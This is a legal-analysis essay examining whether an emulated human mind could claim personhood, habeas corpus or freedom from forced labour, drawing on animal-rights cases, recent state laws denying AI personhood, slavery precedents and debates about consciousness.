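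Hawaii's case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. According to Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026), a trial court dismissed their petition in 2024, ruling that only humans can use common-law habeas corpus. The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in January 2026 in a six-page opinion (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*). In June, the Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, 2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project argues that the lower courts gave "person" its everyday meaning when they should have treated it as a legal term.

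### Whether the copy is human enough

These judges ruled on animals, so applying their reasons to emulations is extrapolation. The Colorado and Hawaii rulings depend on the claimants' species. *Tilikum*, *Breheny* and the Michigan ruling also depend mainly on species, but the judges in each case mentioned capacities that animals lack and a faithful emulation would have.

Suppose the volunteer's sister files her habeas petition in New York. The company will quote DiFiore's statement that extending legal personhood "beyond living humans is not a matter for the courts". DiFiore supported it by citing a 1972 decision about the legal status of the fetus, so she was not thinking only of animals. A judge who takes DiFiore's words literally will rule against the sister, because the copy has no cells and has never been a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

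She could reply that the copy *is* the volunteer, whose personhood nobody ever doubted, so the court would not be extending the law to a new kind of being. She could then use Ackerman's account of slavery to argue that the company is treating a person as property, which was the wrong he described. The company would answer that the volunteer is dead and that the law has never recognised the copy as a person. Ackerman assumed that everyone could tell who was human, so his reasoning does not settle a case where that is disputed.

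The older legal categories also leave open whether the copy is a person. Ackerman relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who divided persons into natural ones, formed by God, and artificial ones, created by human laws for the purposes of society and government. The copy would seem to fit neither category, since engineers would have made it. A judge could conclude that it is not a person, or that Blackstone's list is out of date.

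### Duties, speech and custody

The copy would understand duties as well as the volunteer did, so it would have a much stronger claim than an elephant on this point. Hobbes's objection to animals does not apply to it, because it understands speech. This would remove one of the majority's reasons in *Breheny*, but it would not be enough to win the case. DiFiore wrote only that personhood is "often connected" with duties, and corporations bear duties but cannot use habeas corpus.

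The copy could also speak for itself. The trial judge in Colorado held that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. The sister might face the same objection if the company prevented the copy from communicating. But a judge could order the company to connect the copy to the courtroom and then ask the copy whether it wanted to leave, which no judge could do with Happy.

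Custody is harder to establish. The company could compare the copy to a corporation, which has no body that anyone can lock up. Even Rivera's opinion might not help the sister, because it based the right to liberty on "the sanctity of the body" and described Happy as a "corporeal" animal. The sister could answer that a host can decide where an emulation is and cut it off from the outside world, which nobody can do to a corporation. A judge who thinks of custody as control over someone's movements and contacts might accept that the company holds the copy, but one who thinks it requires physical control of a body would not.

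The copy's case could also fail on the requirement of release. DiFiore pointed out that Happy could not live freely in New York and would only move from one captivity to another. The copy would also have to move to another host. The sister's best precedent on this point is Anne Bissell's case, in which Mansfield decided where a child should live. She could also argue that a host that lets the copy stop work and leave is not a captor, just as a tenant is not the landlord's prisoner. Happy's lawyers could not make that argument, since the sanctuary would also have kept the elephant behind a fence.

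### What a ruling would disturb

The zoos could cite detailed laws that allow people to keep animals in captivity. A company holding an emulation could cite only general rules on copyright, property and contract, so the argument that no law authorizes the captivity would be stronger for the emulation than it was for Happy. But DiFiore defended her ruling partly by saying that the law already treats animals as more than things, and she could list many statutes that protect them from cruelty. None of those statutes protects an emulation, so a judge ruling against one could not give the same defense.

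DiFiore's worry about other owners has less force while nobody runs emulations. Millions of people keep animals, but a ruling on the first emulation would affect only one company and its clients. The objection would grow stronger as more businesses came to depend on emulated workers, so the sister would do better to sue early. The claimants would also be easier to define than "autonomous animals" if the court limited its ruling to faithful copies of particular human brains. The court would still have to decide how faithful a copy must be, and the company would probably argue that this one fell short.

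The highest courts of New York and Colorado said that campaigners for animal rights should turn to the legislature, and a judge could tell the sister the same. The legislature may already have acted, as Utah's did by passing a statute that refuses legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Even where it hasn't, a trial judge may feel unable to help. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that only the state's highest court could change the common-law rule that captured animals are property, and a trial judge might say the same about software. Appeals can also be slow. Happy's case took four years to reach a final ruling, and according to inversecondemnation, an appeal in Hawaii's intermediate court takes two to three years on average. Unless a judge ordered otherwise, the company could keep the copy at work while the case continued.

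## Whether legislatures can refuse personhood in advance

Four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Their legislators were thinking about chatbots, robots, rivers and elephants, not emulations. But if the company ran the copy in one of these states, the volunteer's sister could lose her case before a judge heard any evidence about what the copy is.

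In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) treats the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns to win rights for animals, nature and conscious machines, and expects more such laws. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them personhood or contain related provisions.

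### Where the laws and bills stand

| State | Latest reported status | What the text excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI, inanimate objects, animals and "environmental elements" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | AI |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | Eleven categories, from AI to weather |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate | AI |
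| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | AI, which the bill also declares nonsentient |
| Missouri | Pending in June 2026 | Utah's eleven categories, with a further proposal declaring AI non-sentient |
| South Carolina and Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Utah's eleven categories |

Tennessee's House passed the state's bill 93 to 2 and the Senate passed it 26 to 6, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* reports that the Oklahoma sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, may bring back new versions of the ideas that stalled there.

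The pending bills are harder to track. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a Regulatory Review article by Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, listed them as still before their legislatures in June 2026. The list also included Tennessee's bill, which had been law since April, so it may be out of date on other states too.

Rost observes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate question. Washington's bill followed a local vote that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and the bill's sponsor was attacking "a radical, anti-development agenda". KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed Utah's bill because they hoped legal personhood might bring the lake more water.

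### Which texts would catch an emulation

Tennessee's wording would exclude an emulation most easily. The state's code no longer counts a software program, computer hardware or "any type of machine" as a "person". An emulation could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial because it came from a human brain, but it could hardly deny that it runs as software.

The enacted law is narrower than the original proposal. As first proposed, Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) also defined "life" and "natural person" to exclude machines. According to LegiList, the Senate replaced all the definitions with a single definition of "person" on 6 April 2026. The copy would lose any right that a Tennessee statute gives to a "person", but it could still seek protection under a statute that uses another word or under a rule made by judges. A Tennessee judge would have to use the legislature's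 definition of "person" and could not rely on a dictionary, as Judge Dundy did in Standing Bear's case.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computation. A court would probably find that an emulation fits this definition. The emulation's lawyer might argue that the word "simulating" excludes it, since Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation from an emulation, but legislators rarely write in the vocabulary of neuroscience.

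The Ohio bill would also make some of the sister's evidence useless. It declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbids anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. Standing Bear could tell the court that he felt pain, but an Ohio judge applying state law would have to disregard the same statement from the copy, no matter how many experts agreed with it.

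Other clauses of the bill void any attempt to hold an AI system liable and assign whatever assets it generates to the people responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The company probably could not charge the copy $100,000 for its own scan, but the copy would remain property and the company would own everything it earned. The copy also could not run a corporation that held property for it, because the bill bars AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

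Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) leaves more room for argument. It bars courts, the Legislature, local councils and many agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for anything on a list of excluded entities. It defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but uses that definition only in the last item on the list, which covers members of any "taxonomic domain" other than human beings. Biologists sort living organisms into domains, and an emulation would belong to none of them, so the definition would not by itself exclude the copy. The company would have to show that the copy was "artificial intelligence" or "an inanimate object", and the law defines neither term.

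The copy could argue that its intelligence is natural and runs on new hardware. A judge might well reject that argument, because the bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, said the intent was "to define personhood as a human being". The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, filed against the law in 2025, quotes this remark.

Idaho Code (2022) also leaves AI undefined, and provides only that AI and the other excluded things "shall not be granted personhood". If the copy is the volunteer, it could argue that it is asking the court to recognise the personhood it has had since birth, not to grant it personhood. The company would reply that the volunteer's personhood ended at death. In Utah, if the copy counts as AI, its argument would fail even if the court accepted that its personhood had survived death, because the Utah law forbids recognising personhood as well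 as granting it.

### Liability and the sponsors' other reasons

The sponsors' most practical concern is that companies will blame their software. Maynard presented the Oklahoma bill as a way to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry 2025) criticises the reasoning of legislators in Idaho and Utah but agrees, mainly because of this danger, that AI should not be a legal person now.

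Kalantry compares AI with a corporation, whose investors are usually not liable for its debts. If AI had this kind of personhood, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car might be able to sue only the software, which has no money. The law could make developers provide insurance or assets for it, but nobody knows how much harm AI can do, so the amount set aside might be too small. Courts could let victims reach the developer's own assets in cases of fraud, but they rarely do this with corporations.

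The same danger would arise with an emulation. Suppose the copy makes a mistake that bankrupts one of the company's clients. The company, which collected the fees, says that an experienced accountant with a mind of its own made the mistake. The client is left to sue a mind that owns nothing. Under Ohio's bill, the owner or user would be responsible, and calling the system "aligned" would be no excuse on its own. (The bill is gentler on parent companies, which would be liable only in certain cases, such as deliberately underfunding a subsidiary.)

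But a legislature can prevent this without denying anyone personhood. Employers already pay for many of the mistakes their employees make at work, even though the employees are persons. Kalantry notes that California has barred defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A state could make the host pay for all the harm the copy causes and still give the copy a right to stop working. The liability argument supports laws like California's, but it is a poor reason to deny the copy that right.

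The sponsors also wanted to settle the matter before people came to rely on a different answer. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* mentions attempts to run chatbots for public office and suicides among people attached to AI companions. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions.

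Some of the reasons were religious. Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". Rost reports that when the sponsor of Ohio's bill was asked how he could be sure AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. People who share that belief could still disagree about whether a copy of a human mind also bears God's image.

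### The comparison with embryos

Idaho and Utah refuse personhood to AI but protect embryos as human beings in parts of their criminal law. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing an embryo, and Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development". When Kalantry asked Brooks whether embryos were people, Brooks said that "pre-birth entities are persons". Kalantry concludes that legislators in both states use a genetic test, under which everything genetically human is a person and nothing else is. Tennessee's original bill both counted an embryo as a human being from fertilisation and excluded software from "life".

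Kalantry objects that a genetic test cannot explain why both states still treat corporations as legal persons. The sponsors could fairly reply that corporations are persons only for human convenience and the test is meant for natural persons. Kalantry also suggests that if embryos count because they may become people, AI should count too, since some experts predict it will come to share human characteristics. This comparison is loose because an embryo can itself grow into a person, whereas engineers are more likely to replace today's chatbots with different systems.

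An emulation is a harder case for the genetic test than a chatbot is. It would have no genome, but it would have a lifetime of human memories, which an embryo with a human genome lacks. A legislator who values embryos for the people they may become would struggle to explain why an emulation has no value, since it already has the kind of mind that an embryo may one day develop. But one who values living human organisms as such could exclude emulations without contradiction.

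Kalantry prefers a framework by the law dean Jessica Berg. Under it, only humans who have been born alive are natural persons, but the law may recognise another being as a "juridical person" if it has morally relevant interests, for example because it can suffer, or if recognition would benefit society. Lawmakers can then limit that being's rights to protect everyone else. Kalantry thinks current AI has no such interests. An emulated mind that could suffer would have them, and the framework would let a legislature give it a right to stop work without giving it a vote.

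### Sunset clauses and review

According to Rost, none of these laws and bills expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes present AI from later systems. Rost does not claim that today's systems are conscious, but objects that there is no procedure for correcting a ban that turns out to be wrong. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Such guesses are weak evidence about consciousness, but they are a reason to revisit the question.

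Rost suggests a ten-year sunset clause, under which a ban would lapse unless legislators renewed it. A state could instead require a review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that understanding of AI minds had materially changed. Rost also points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which can consider new science in its advice.

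Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, compare the Ohio bill with the model American law on brain death, which relies on scientific indicators that experts revise. Under the Ohio bill, no test could ever show that an AI system was conscious. They also worry that the bill's definition of AI would cover a brain implant that restores memory, and ask whether the patient could still marry. The worry seems exaggerated, since the bill denies status to AI systems, not to the people who use them. The question would become serious if surgeons replaced a brain piece by piece until little original tissue remained.

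A ten-year limit on the ban might suit chatbots better than emulations. If human emulation is decades away, as the Allen Institute's article suggests, legislators could renew the ban several times out of habit before anyone ran one. It might be better to require a review once researchers have emulated a whole mammal brain. The rules making companies pay for harm could be permanent, because they do not depend on what AI systems feel.

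### The lawsuit against Utah's law

On 29 January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Utah lawyer, asked a state trial court in Salt Lake City to strike down the Utah law. Brooks had cited the group's case for Happy the elephant as one reason for the bill.

The plaintiffs argue mainly from the separation of powers. Utah adopted the common law in 1898, and they say judges should decide who has rights under it. In their view, the Legislature may change the law but may not dictate legal conclusions to the courts. They also rely on the state constitution's "open courts" clause, which limits the Legislature's power to abolish legal remedies.

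In March 2025 the state asked the court to dismiss the case. The Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* argues that the law takes away no existing right and "merely codifies" the principle that only humans and recognised entities are legal persons. It also argues that the plaintiffs lack standing because the law has not injured them. Someone in a dispute over a pet trust, for example, would have a more direct interest. The plaintiffs had relied on a Utah doctrine that let suitable parties raise matters of great public importance without a personal injury, but the Legislature had just voted to abolish that doctrine from 7 May 2025. In April the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) replied that it was not asking the court to make any animal a person, only to stop the 2024 Legislature from permanently binding judges and later legislatures.

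The separation-of-powers claim is harder to win than it sounds, because legislatures often replace common-law rules with statutes. If Utah's legislators can abolish a common-law claim, they can probably decide who may bring one. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about later legislatures, since one legislature normally cannot bind the next. But the same rule makes this part of the law almost harmless, because a future Legislature could pass a statute recognising emulations, and courts would normally apply the newer statute. Judges and city councils could not override the law in this way.

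The court does not appear to have ruled. The Nonhuman Rights Project's year-end email, *The future of justice is not just for humans* (2025), lists the suit without a result, and Rost described it as pending in June 2026. A dismissal for lack of standing would leave the law's validity undecided. The copy would have the personal stake that the state demands, but to challenge the law it would first need a judge to accept it as a party, and the law forbids the judge to recognise it.

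### What a state definition cannot change

These laws determine personhood only under state law. The US Constitution requires state judges to follow it and federal statutes even where their own state's law conflicts. Utah's text reflects this limit by defining legal personhood as rights and obligations "under the laws of this state". Federal law determines whether the copy is in slavery under the Thirteenth Amendment or is a "person" under the Peonage Act.

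If a state could narrow the Thirteenth Amendment with a definition, a Southern legislature could have restored slavery in 1866 by declaring that freed people were not persons. In *Bailey* the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama use a rule of evidence to reach a forbidden result, and a state could not use a definition to reach one either. The Peonage Act also voids state laws that maintain or enforce peonage. If a federal court found that the copy was a person under the Act and that the company was forcing it to work off a debt, Tennessee's definition would be no defence. Federal prosecutors could bring the case even if the copy had no power to sue.

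The copy would still have to show that the wording of federal law includes it. The company could cite the state laws as evidence of what Americans mean by "person". Laws passed since 2022 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1865 or 1867, but an unsure judge might be reluctant to contradict four state legislatures.

State law would also govern most of the copy's daily affairs. A state that denied it personhood could prevent it from making a contract, keeping its wages, inheriting from the volunteer or suing the company for a broken promise. State laws on assault, kidnapping and murder would probably not protect it either, and deleting the copy might not be a crime if the company owned the file.

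State courts might also refuse habeas corpus. That would be a serious loss, because a private company holds the copy and federal habeas corpus is mainly for people held by governments. Even a federal lawsuit could be difficult, since under federal procedure state law determines whether some kinds of party can sue.

### Repealing a statute and reversing *Dred Scott*

These laws, like Taney's ruling that no descendant of enslaved Africans could be an American citizen, decide the status of a whole class before a court has heard from the individual. A Utah judge who classified the copy as artificial intelligence would have no reason to ask what it remembered or whether it objected to its work.

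Taney, however, was excluding millions of living people, many of whose ancestors had been citizens when the states adopted the Constitution. The state legislators have not excluded any emulation that exists. They were also elected, and they settled the limits of personhood themselves, as the New York judges in *Breheny* thought legislatures should. If they were wrong, a later legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary vote, whereas reversing Taney took a civil war and a constitutional amendment.

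Repeal may be much harder in practice. The copy has no vote, and by the time it exists, companies may have invested heavily in emulated workers and may claim compensation if a new law frees them. Legislators who act now face less of that pressure, which is a reason to decide early, but they are also deciding without a claimant in front of them. With a sunset clause, the companies would need a majority to keep the ban on personhood, rather than the copy's supporters needing one to end it.

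## Whether enslaved people are a sound comparison for emulated minds

A lawyer who cites *Somerset* or the Peonage Act on behalf of an emulated mind treats enslaved people as its closest legal counterpart. Several writers on artificial minds have made the same comparison. Their critics object that the comparison is based on a misreading of what the slavery cases decided and is insulting to the people in them.

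### What writers have taken from slavery law

Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, describes three ways the law could treat an upload. If it is only property, its owner may play, freeze, rewind or erase it like a recording. If it has some rights but no personhood, the law would forbid harmful alterations and regulate its disposal, much as it does with livestock. Muzyka likens this middle status to that of a Roman slave, whom the Romans defined as "a talking instrument". The third option is full personhood. Muzyka finds the middle option quite plausible, because lawyers expect a person to have a body and human parents.

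Eliades' *A Precedential Peek at Personhood and the Technological Singularity*, a survey of US Supreme Court decisions for the Northeastern University Law Review, draws a different warning from *Dred Scott*. Chief Justice Taney treated Black Americans as persons but left them with almost no constitutional rights by denying that they could be citizens. Eliades infers that a new claimant could win personhood and still gain very little if a court then put it in an inferior class of persons. The survey is mainly about superintelligent machines. Eliades raises the question of whether an uploaded mind would be human but does not answer it.

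In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, calls personhood "a mutable characteristic", because American law has denied rights to some humans, given others fewer rights than their neighbours, and granted rights to corporations. She expects judges to have to reconsider it for AI. If nobody can tell whether an AI is sentient, she thinks "the ethical tie" should go to the AI. She defines sentience as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, together with awareness of oneself and one's place in the world. A faithful emulation would easily meet that definition, which leaves out pain, the main reason many people would care about an emulation.

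In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) use slavery as evidence that law works badly when it treats one being as both a person and a thing. Roman slaves ran businesses for their owners, but under early Roman law nobody could sue them. American states disagreed over whether to count enslaved people for political representation and whether to return those who reached free soil. Alexander and colleagues expect similar contradictions when people want to marry a humanlike machine, leave it money or let it sign contracts. They conclude that the law should probably recognise some future systems as persons for the sake of coherence, even if those systems have no moral claim to personhood.

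Legal consistency is a weak protection for a captive, though, because a court can also achieve it by taking rights away. For example, Mississippi judges made their state's law of slavery more consistent by refusing a free woman the legacy her father left her.

### The objection that enslaved people were always persons

Forrest's lesson depends on the claim that the concept of a person has historically expanded to include new members. An opponent can deny this, as Judge Ackerman did in the Michigan chimpanzee case, on the grounds that enslaved people had always been persons.

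Boyle (2011), in *Endowed by Their Creator?*, illustrates the difficulty for machines with Hal, an imagined computer that petitions for habeas corpus under the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments to stop its makers from wiping it. People who fought for racial and sexual equality faced enormous political resistance, but they had a straightforward argument that they were human and that all humans are entitled to be legal persons. Hal cannot make that argument because it is not human.

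A lawyer might make the more modest claim that the slavery cases show habeas corpus is flexible enough to cover someone the law does not yet call a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project used *Somerset* and *Lemmon* partly in this way for Happy the elephant. But the cases show this flexibility only if enslaved people differed from free people in some way that mattered, and the only difference was a label that slaveholders' law had attached to them. Apart from that label, the courts were using the writ as they always had, to release human beings from unlawful captivity.

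The comparison can also do harm, as Judge Wilson warned in Happy's case. Even a careful campaigner who makes it is using Black people's struggle for an unrelated cause. With emulations the insult would be different, because the comparison sets enslaved people beside software, and slaveholders also treated people as equipment. The volunteer may differ from Somerset in another way too, since Muzyka remarks that anyone who can afford an upload can also afford a squad of lawyers.

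Ehrett grounds the objection in the American tradition he defends, in which rights follow from human nature. In this tradition, people have a right to speak freely because they are by nature speaking beings, and a government can violate that right but cannot destroy it. On this account, slaveholders' law was wrong about enslaved people from the beginning. He also warns against basing personhood on intelligence. Intelligence comes in degrees, so personhood would too, and people with intellectual disabilities would have less of it.

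That warning counts against Forrest's definition of sentience, which includes problem-solving. It counts much less against emulations, because an emulation's claim depends on whom it copies, not on its intelligence. An emulation of someone with an intellectual disability would have as good a claim as an emulation of a judge. Ehrett could answer that human nature includes a living body. He does not discuss emulations, but the idea that engineers could reproduce human nature is hard to reconcile with a tradition in which God creates it.

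### The copy as someone who already had rights

The copy's best answer is to accept the objection and argue that it has always been a person too, because it is the volunteer. A judge who rejected this claim would take away a status the volunteer had held since birth. The copy would then resemble the free Black citizens in Curtis's dissent, whom Taney's ruling stripped of citizenship.

Muzyka argues that an upload would keep the original person's rights, fortune and debts without inheritance proceedings. A person's legal identity does not depend on how much of their body is original, and someone with a neuroprosthetic arm is still the same person. Muzyka regards an artificial brain as one more prosthesis.

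But surgeons fit a prosthesis to a living patient, while the current method of scanning destroys the brain. Alexander and colleagues explain that international law lets a state revoke someone's legal identity, meaning official recognition as an individual, only in very narrow circumstances, which helps the copy's claim to the volunteer's identity. Yet the United Nations definition they quote also provides that a death certificate retires a legal identity, and the volunteer would have a death certificate before the copy first ran. The volunteer's sister could ask a court to cancel the certificate, as courts do when a missing person comes home, but a missing person returns in the same body and the copy would not.

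The argument has a logical problem once there are two copies. If copies A and B are both the volunteer, they must be the same person. But A may refuse to work while B agrees, and A may know things that B doesn't. They are plainly two individuals, so at most one of them can be the volunteer, and nothing shows which one. A company could therefore weaken the first copy's claim by starting a second.

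If several copies claim to be the same volunteer, a court could consider what each one is asking for. Only one claimant can have the volunteer's house, marriage or vote, but ten copies can all be free from forced labour without taking anything from one another. A judge might require a copy to prove that it is the same person as the volunteer before awarding it the house, yet let any copy stop work if it carried on the volunteer's memories and character. No court has drawn this distinction for copies, and a judge would have to explain why resemblance is enough for liberty but not for property.

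Muzyka considers three ways to handle an upload whose original is still alive:

- The owner could keep it paused until the original dies.
- The law could treat it as an adolescent for three to five years, with the original countersigning most of what it does.
- The law could treat it at once as an independent adult, a "fully grown descendant" with the same surname but without the original's copyrights or seats on company boards.

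The adolescent model is uncomfortably close to indenture. Muzyka also notices a loophole in it, which is that the upload of a five-year-old would come of age when the child was ten.

The descendant model works best when there are several copies, but a descendant is someone new, so a copy could not rely on the rights the volunteer already had. Human descendants are persons because they are human, and the dispute is over whether the copy is human enough. The copy would have to argue that it has whatever made it wrong to enslave the volunteer, such as memories, plans and a will of its own. This is a good moral argument, but to accept it a court would have to extend personhood to a mind without a human body, and the slavery cases are no precedent for that.

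### Citing the cases for their method

A lawyer can also use *Somerset* without saying that the copy is like Somerset himself. The lawyer could even take Mansfield's demand for positive law from *Harrison v. Evans*, the case about fines on Protestant dissenters, and leave slavery out. In *Standing Bear*, a judge read the general word "person" without adding a requirement of citizenship. In Anne Bissell's case, a court moved someone from one custodian to another.

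This answers much of the complaint about racism, since none of these arguments depends on enslaved people being like software. Some slavery cases are still risky to quote. In the judgment that freed Somerset, Mansfield also accepted that a contract to sell a slave was valid in England. A lawyer who cites the judgment for its reasoning about force should say that the part about sales was wrong.

Even with careful citation, a court must first accept the copy as someone who can be held. The Protestant dissenters, Standing Bear and Anne Bissell were all human, like everyone in the slavery cases.

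### Doubt about consciousness

People would immediately suggest that emulations feel nothing, which nobody in Mansfield's court suggested about Somerset. In 2016 the economist Caplan debated the future of emulations with Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em*. Caplan predicted that a large majority of them would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He considered this a great outcome for humans, who would be fabulously rich, because he doubted that emulations would be conscious. He wrote that emulations would suffer no more than "paper in a paper-shredder".

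One of Caplan's readers, Dan Hill, asked which part of a mind an engineer would leave out to get an emulation that works but does not feel. It is a good question, but it does not settle whether a working emulation would feel. If consciousness depends on living tissue, a perfect program could lack it even though the engineer left nothing out.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing pointed out that we have no direct evidence of other people's minds either. Boyle expects judges to assume that humans are conscious anyway, and to demand more proof from anything else. An emulation could offer better proof than Hal. A chatbot trained on human writing may talk about pain whether or not it feels any, while a faithful emulation would do so because of the same internal causes as in the volunteer. There would be less doubt about whether the emulation was conscious than about a chatbot, but far more than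 there ever was about Somerset.

The law does not make humans pass such a test. Eliades cites *Cruzan* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let a state assert an interest in preserving the life of a woman in a vegetative state without judging the quality of that life. An emulation would have to produce evidence that nobody asks of a human patient. Forrest's rule for ties would ease that burden, and it is supported by the difference between the possible errors: protecting a copy that feels nothing loses the company some labour, while refusing to protect one that suffers may allow harm that lasts for years and recurs in every duplicate. But the rule covers only ties, not every case of doubt, and it does not specify how much evidence makes a tie.

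### Copies and selection

Slaveholders who lost a case lost a worker. A company that loses one copy can start another from the same file that evening.

Copying would also give employers knowledge that no slaveholder had. In Caplan's account, an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and record their best performance. It could then demand the same from all the others by threatening them with horrible pain. Caplan sees little reason to fear an organised rebellion, because employers could choose docile people to scan.

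Another reader, Peter McCluskey, doubted that owners could keep such control. If an owner checked on fast-running emulations once a day, three or four years might pass for them between checks. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries, a setting in which he thought slavery had not worked well. His calculation assumes that emulations run more than a thousand times faster than people, so it has little bearing on slower ones.

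Selecting emulated minds for docility would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the old cases, which usually began when someone refused to stay. Somerset ran away, Bailey left his job and a worker jumped off the *María Luz*. A copy chosen for its obedience might never ask to leave. Under *Clyatt*, peonage depends on whether the worker can quit, so a court could still find that the copy was forced to work, but only if someone brought the case.

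Alexander and colleagues raise a different difficulty about today's AI models. It is unclear which instance would hold the rights if a company runs one model in many places, or whose obligations would survive if it merges two models. A running emulation is easier to identify because it builds up its own memories from the moment it starts. But if a host could merge two copies or edit one, a court would face questions that never arose in slavery cases.

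### Dependence on the host

Somerset could walk away from Steuart, but an emulated mind would need another host to run it. Ehrett compares AI systems to "fish in an aquarium". But dependence does not by itself justify forced labour. Infants and hospital patients also need constant support, and nobody thinks this entitles a hospital to make its patients work.

In one respect the copy would be safer than a freed slave with no money, who would starve without food. A copy that could not pay for its servers might be kept in storage. Alexander and colleagues note that a host can pause an AI system without permanent harm, and arguably without any harm at all.

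But pausing can do great harm even if nobody feels it happen. Muzyka imagines a family that cannot let go of a dead relative and switches on the relative's upload only for birthdays, holidays and anniversaries. The relative would notice no gaps, yet would see the family age by years in what felt like a few weeks. A host could do the same to a copy that refused to work. The volunteer's sister might never find out whether the company had paused the file or erased it.

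### No free community to join

Somerset's godparents went to court for him. Louis Napoleon, a Black New Yorker, applied for the writ in *Lemmon*, and free Indian merchants took up the campaign that ended indenture. The first emulation would have no free emulations to raise money for it, hide it or explain its situation to a judge.

It would depend on human sympathy, which Caplan thinks evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. Boyle's experience partly supports this. When Boyle presented Hal's case to a group of distinguished jurists, several wanted to limit constitutional personhood to living humans born of a man and a woman, and Hal's pleas did not move them. Boyle still expects many people to feel uneasy about dismissing such pleas, because they remember earlier exclusions with shame.

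The copy has one advantage over Hal because it remembers people who loved the volunteer. The sister has a more personal reason to act than most strangers who petitioned for enslaved people. That advantage would fade with time, since a copy started from the same file a century later would have no living friends. A company could also avoid such petitioners by scanning people without close relatives.

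### Corporations and animals

Corporations are better evidence than freed slaves that the law can create a new kind of person. Eliades recounts that in 1886 the Supreme Court said it did not want to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause covers corporations, because all the justices thought it did.

The comparison with corporations is less useful than it looks. Adam Winkler, a constitutional law professor, found in *We the Corporations* that the Supreme Court has more often treated a corporation as an association asserting its members' rights than as a person with rights of its own. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), the Court looked behind the bank to "the real persons who come into court". In *Citizens United* (2010), it protected corporate political speech because it saw corporations as associations of citizens. Most artificial minds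 would have no members whose rights they could assert. An emulation might point to the volunteer whose brain was scanned, but it would have to show either that it is the volunteer or that it may speak for someone who is dead.

A corporation set up around the copy could hold its wages and sue for them, and a judge would not have to decide whether the copy was the same person as the volunteer. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge such conveniences but reject the model for humanlike systems. A corporation organises people's rights and duties, so the AI itself would remain an object that someone else controlled. In their example, a court can dissolve a grandfather's art supply business but not the grandfather himself. Governments can also withdraw a corporation's rights when policy changes, but they are not supposed to be able to withdraw freedom from slavery.

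Corporate rights might even strengthen the host's legal position. Ehrett describes a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, by the parents of a teenager who killed himself after using its service. The company argued that the First Amendment protects speech regardless of its source. Ehrett reads this partly as a claim that a chatbot's output is its owner's speech. If a court accepted that claim for emulations, an emulation's request to stop work would legally be a statement by its host.

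Animal law protects animals without making them legal persons. A legislature could add emulations to a cruelty statute if it thought they might suffer, and leave the question of identity open. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, contrast "singularist" theories of personhood with "clustered" ones. If personhood is a cluster of separate entitlements, lawmakers could combine a ban on cruelty from animal law with a bank account from corporate law and a right to quit from the law on forced labour.

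Alexander and colleagues distrust such hybrids because they mix persons in their own right with persons that exist only through other people's decisions. That worry is reasonable, but a legislature unsure about consciousness may prefer partial protection to none. The value of partial protection would depend largely on whether it included the right to quit. Dunning disclaimed any right to kill Somerset but still claimed his service. Similarly, if the law banned only cruelty, an inspector could fine the company for hurting the copy, but the company could still keep it at work.
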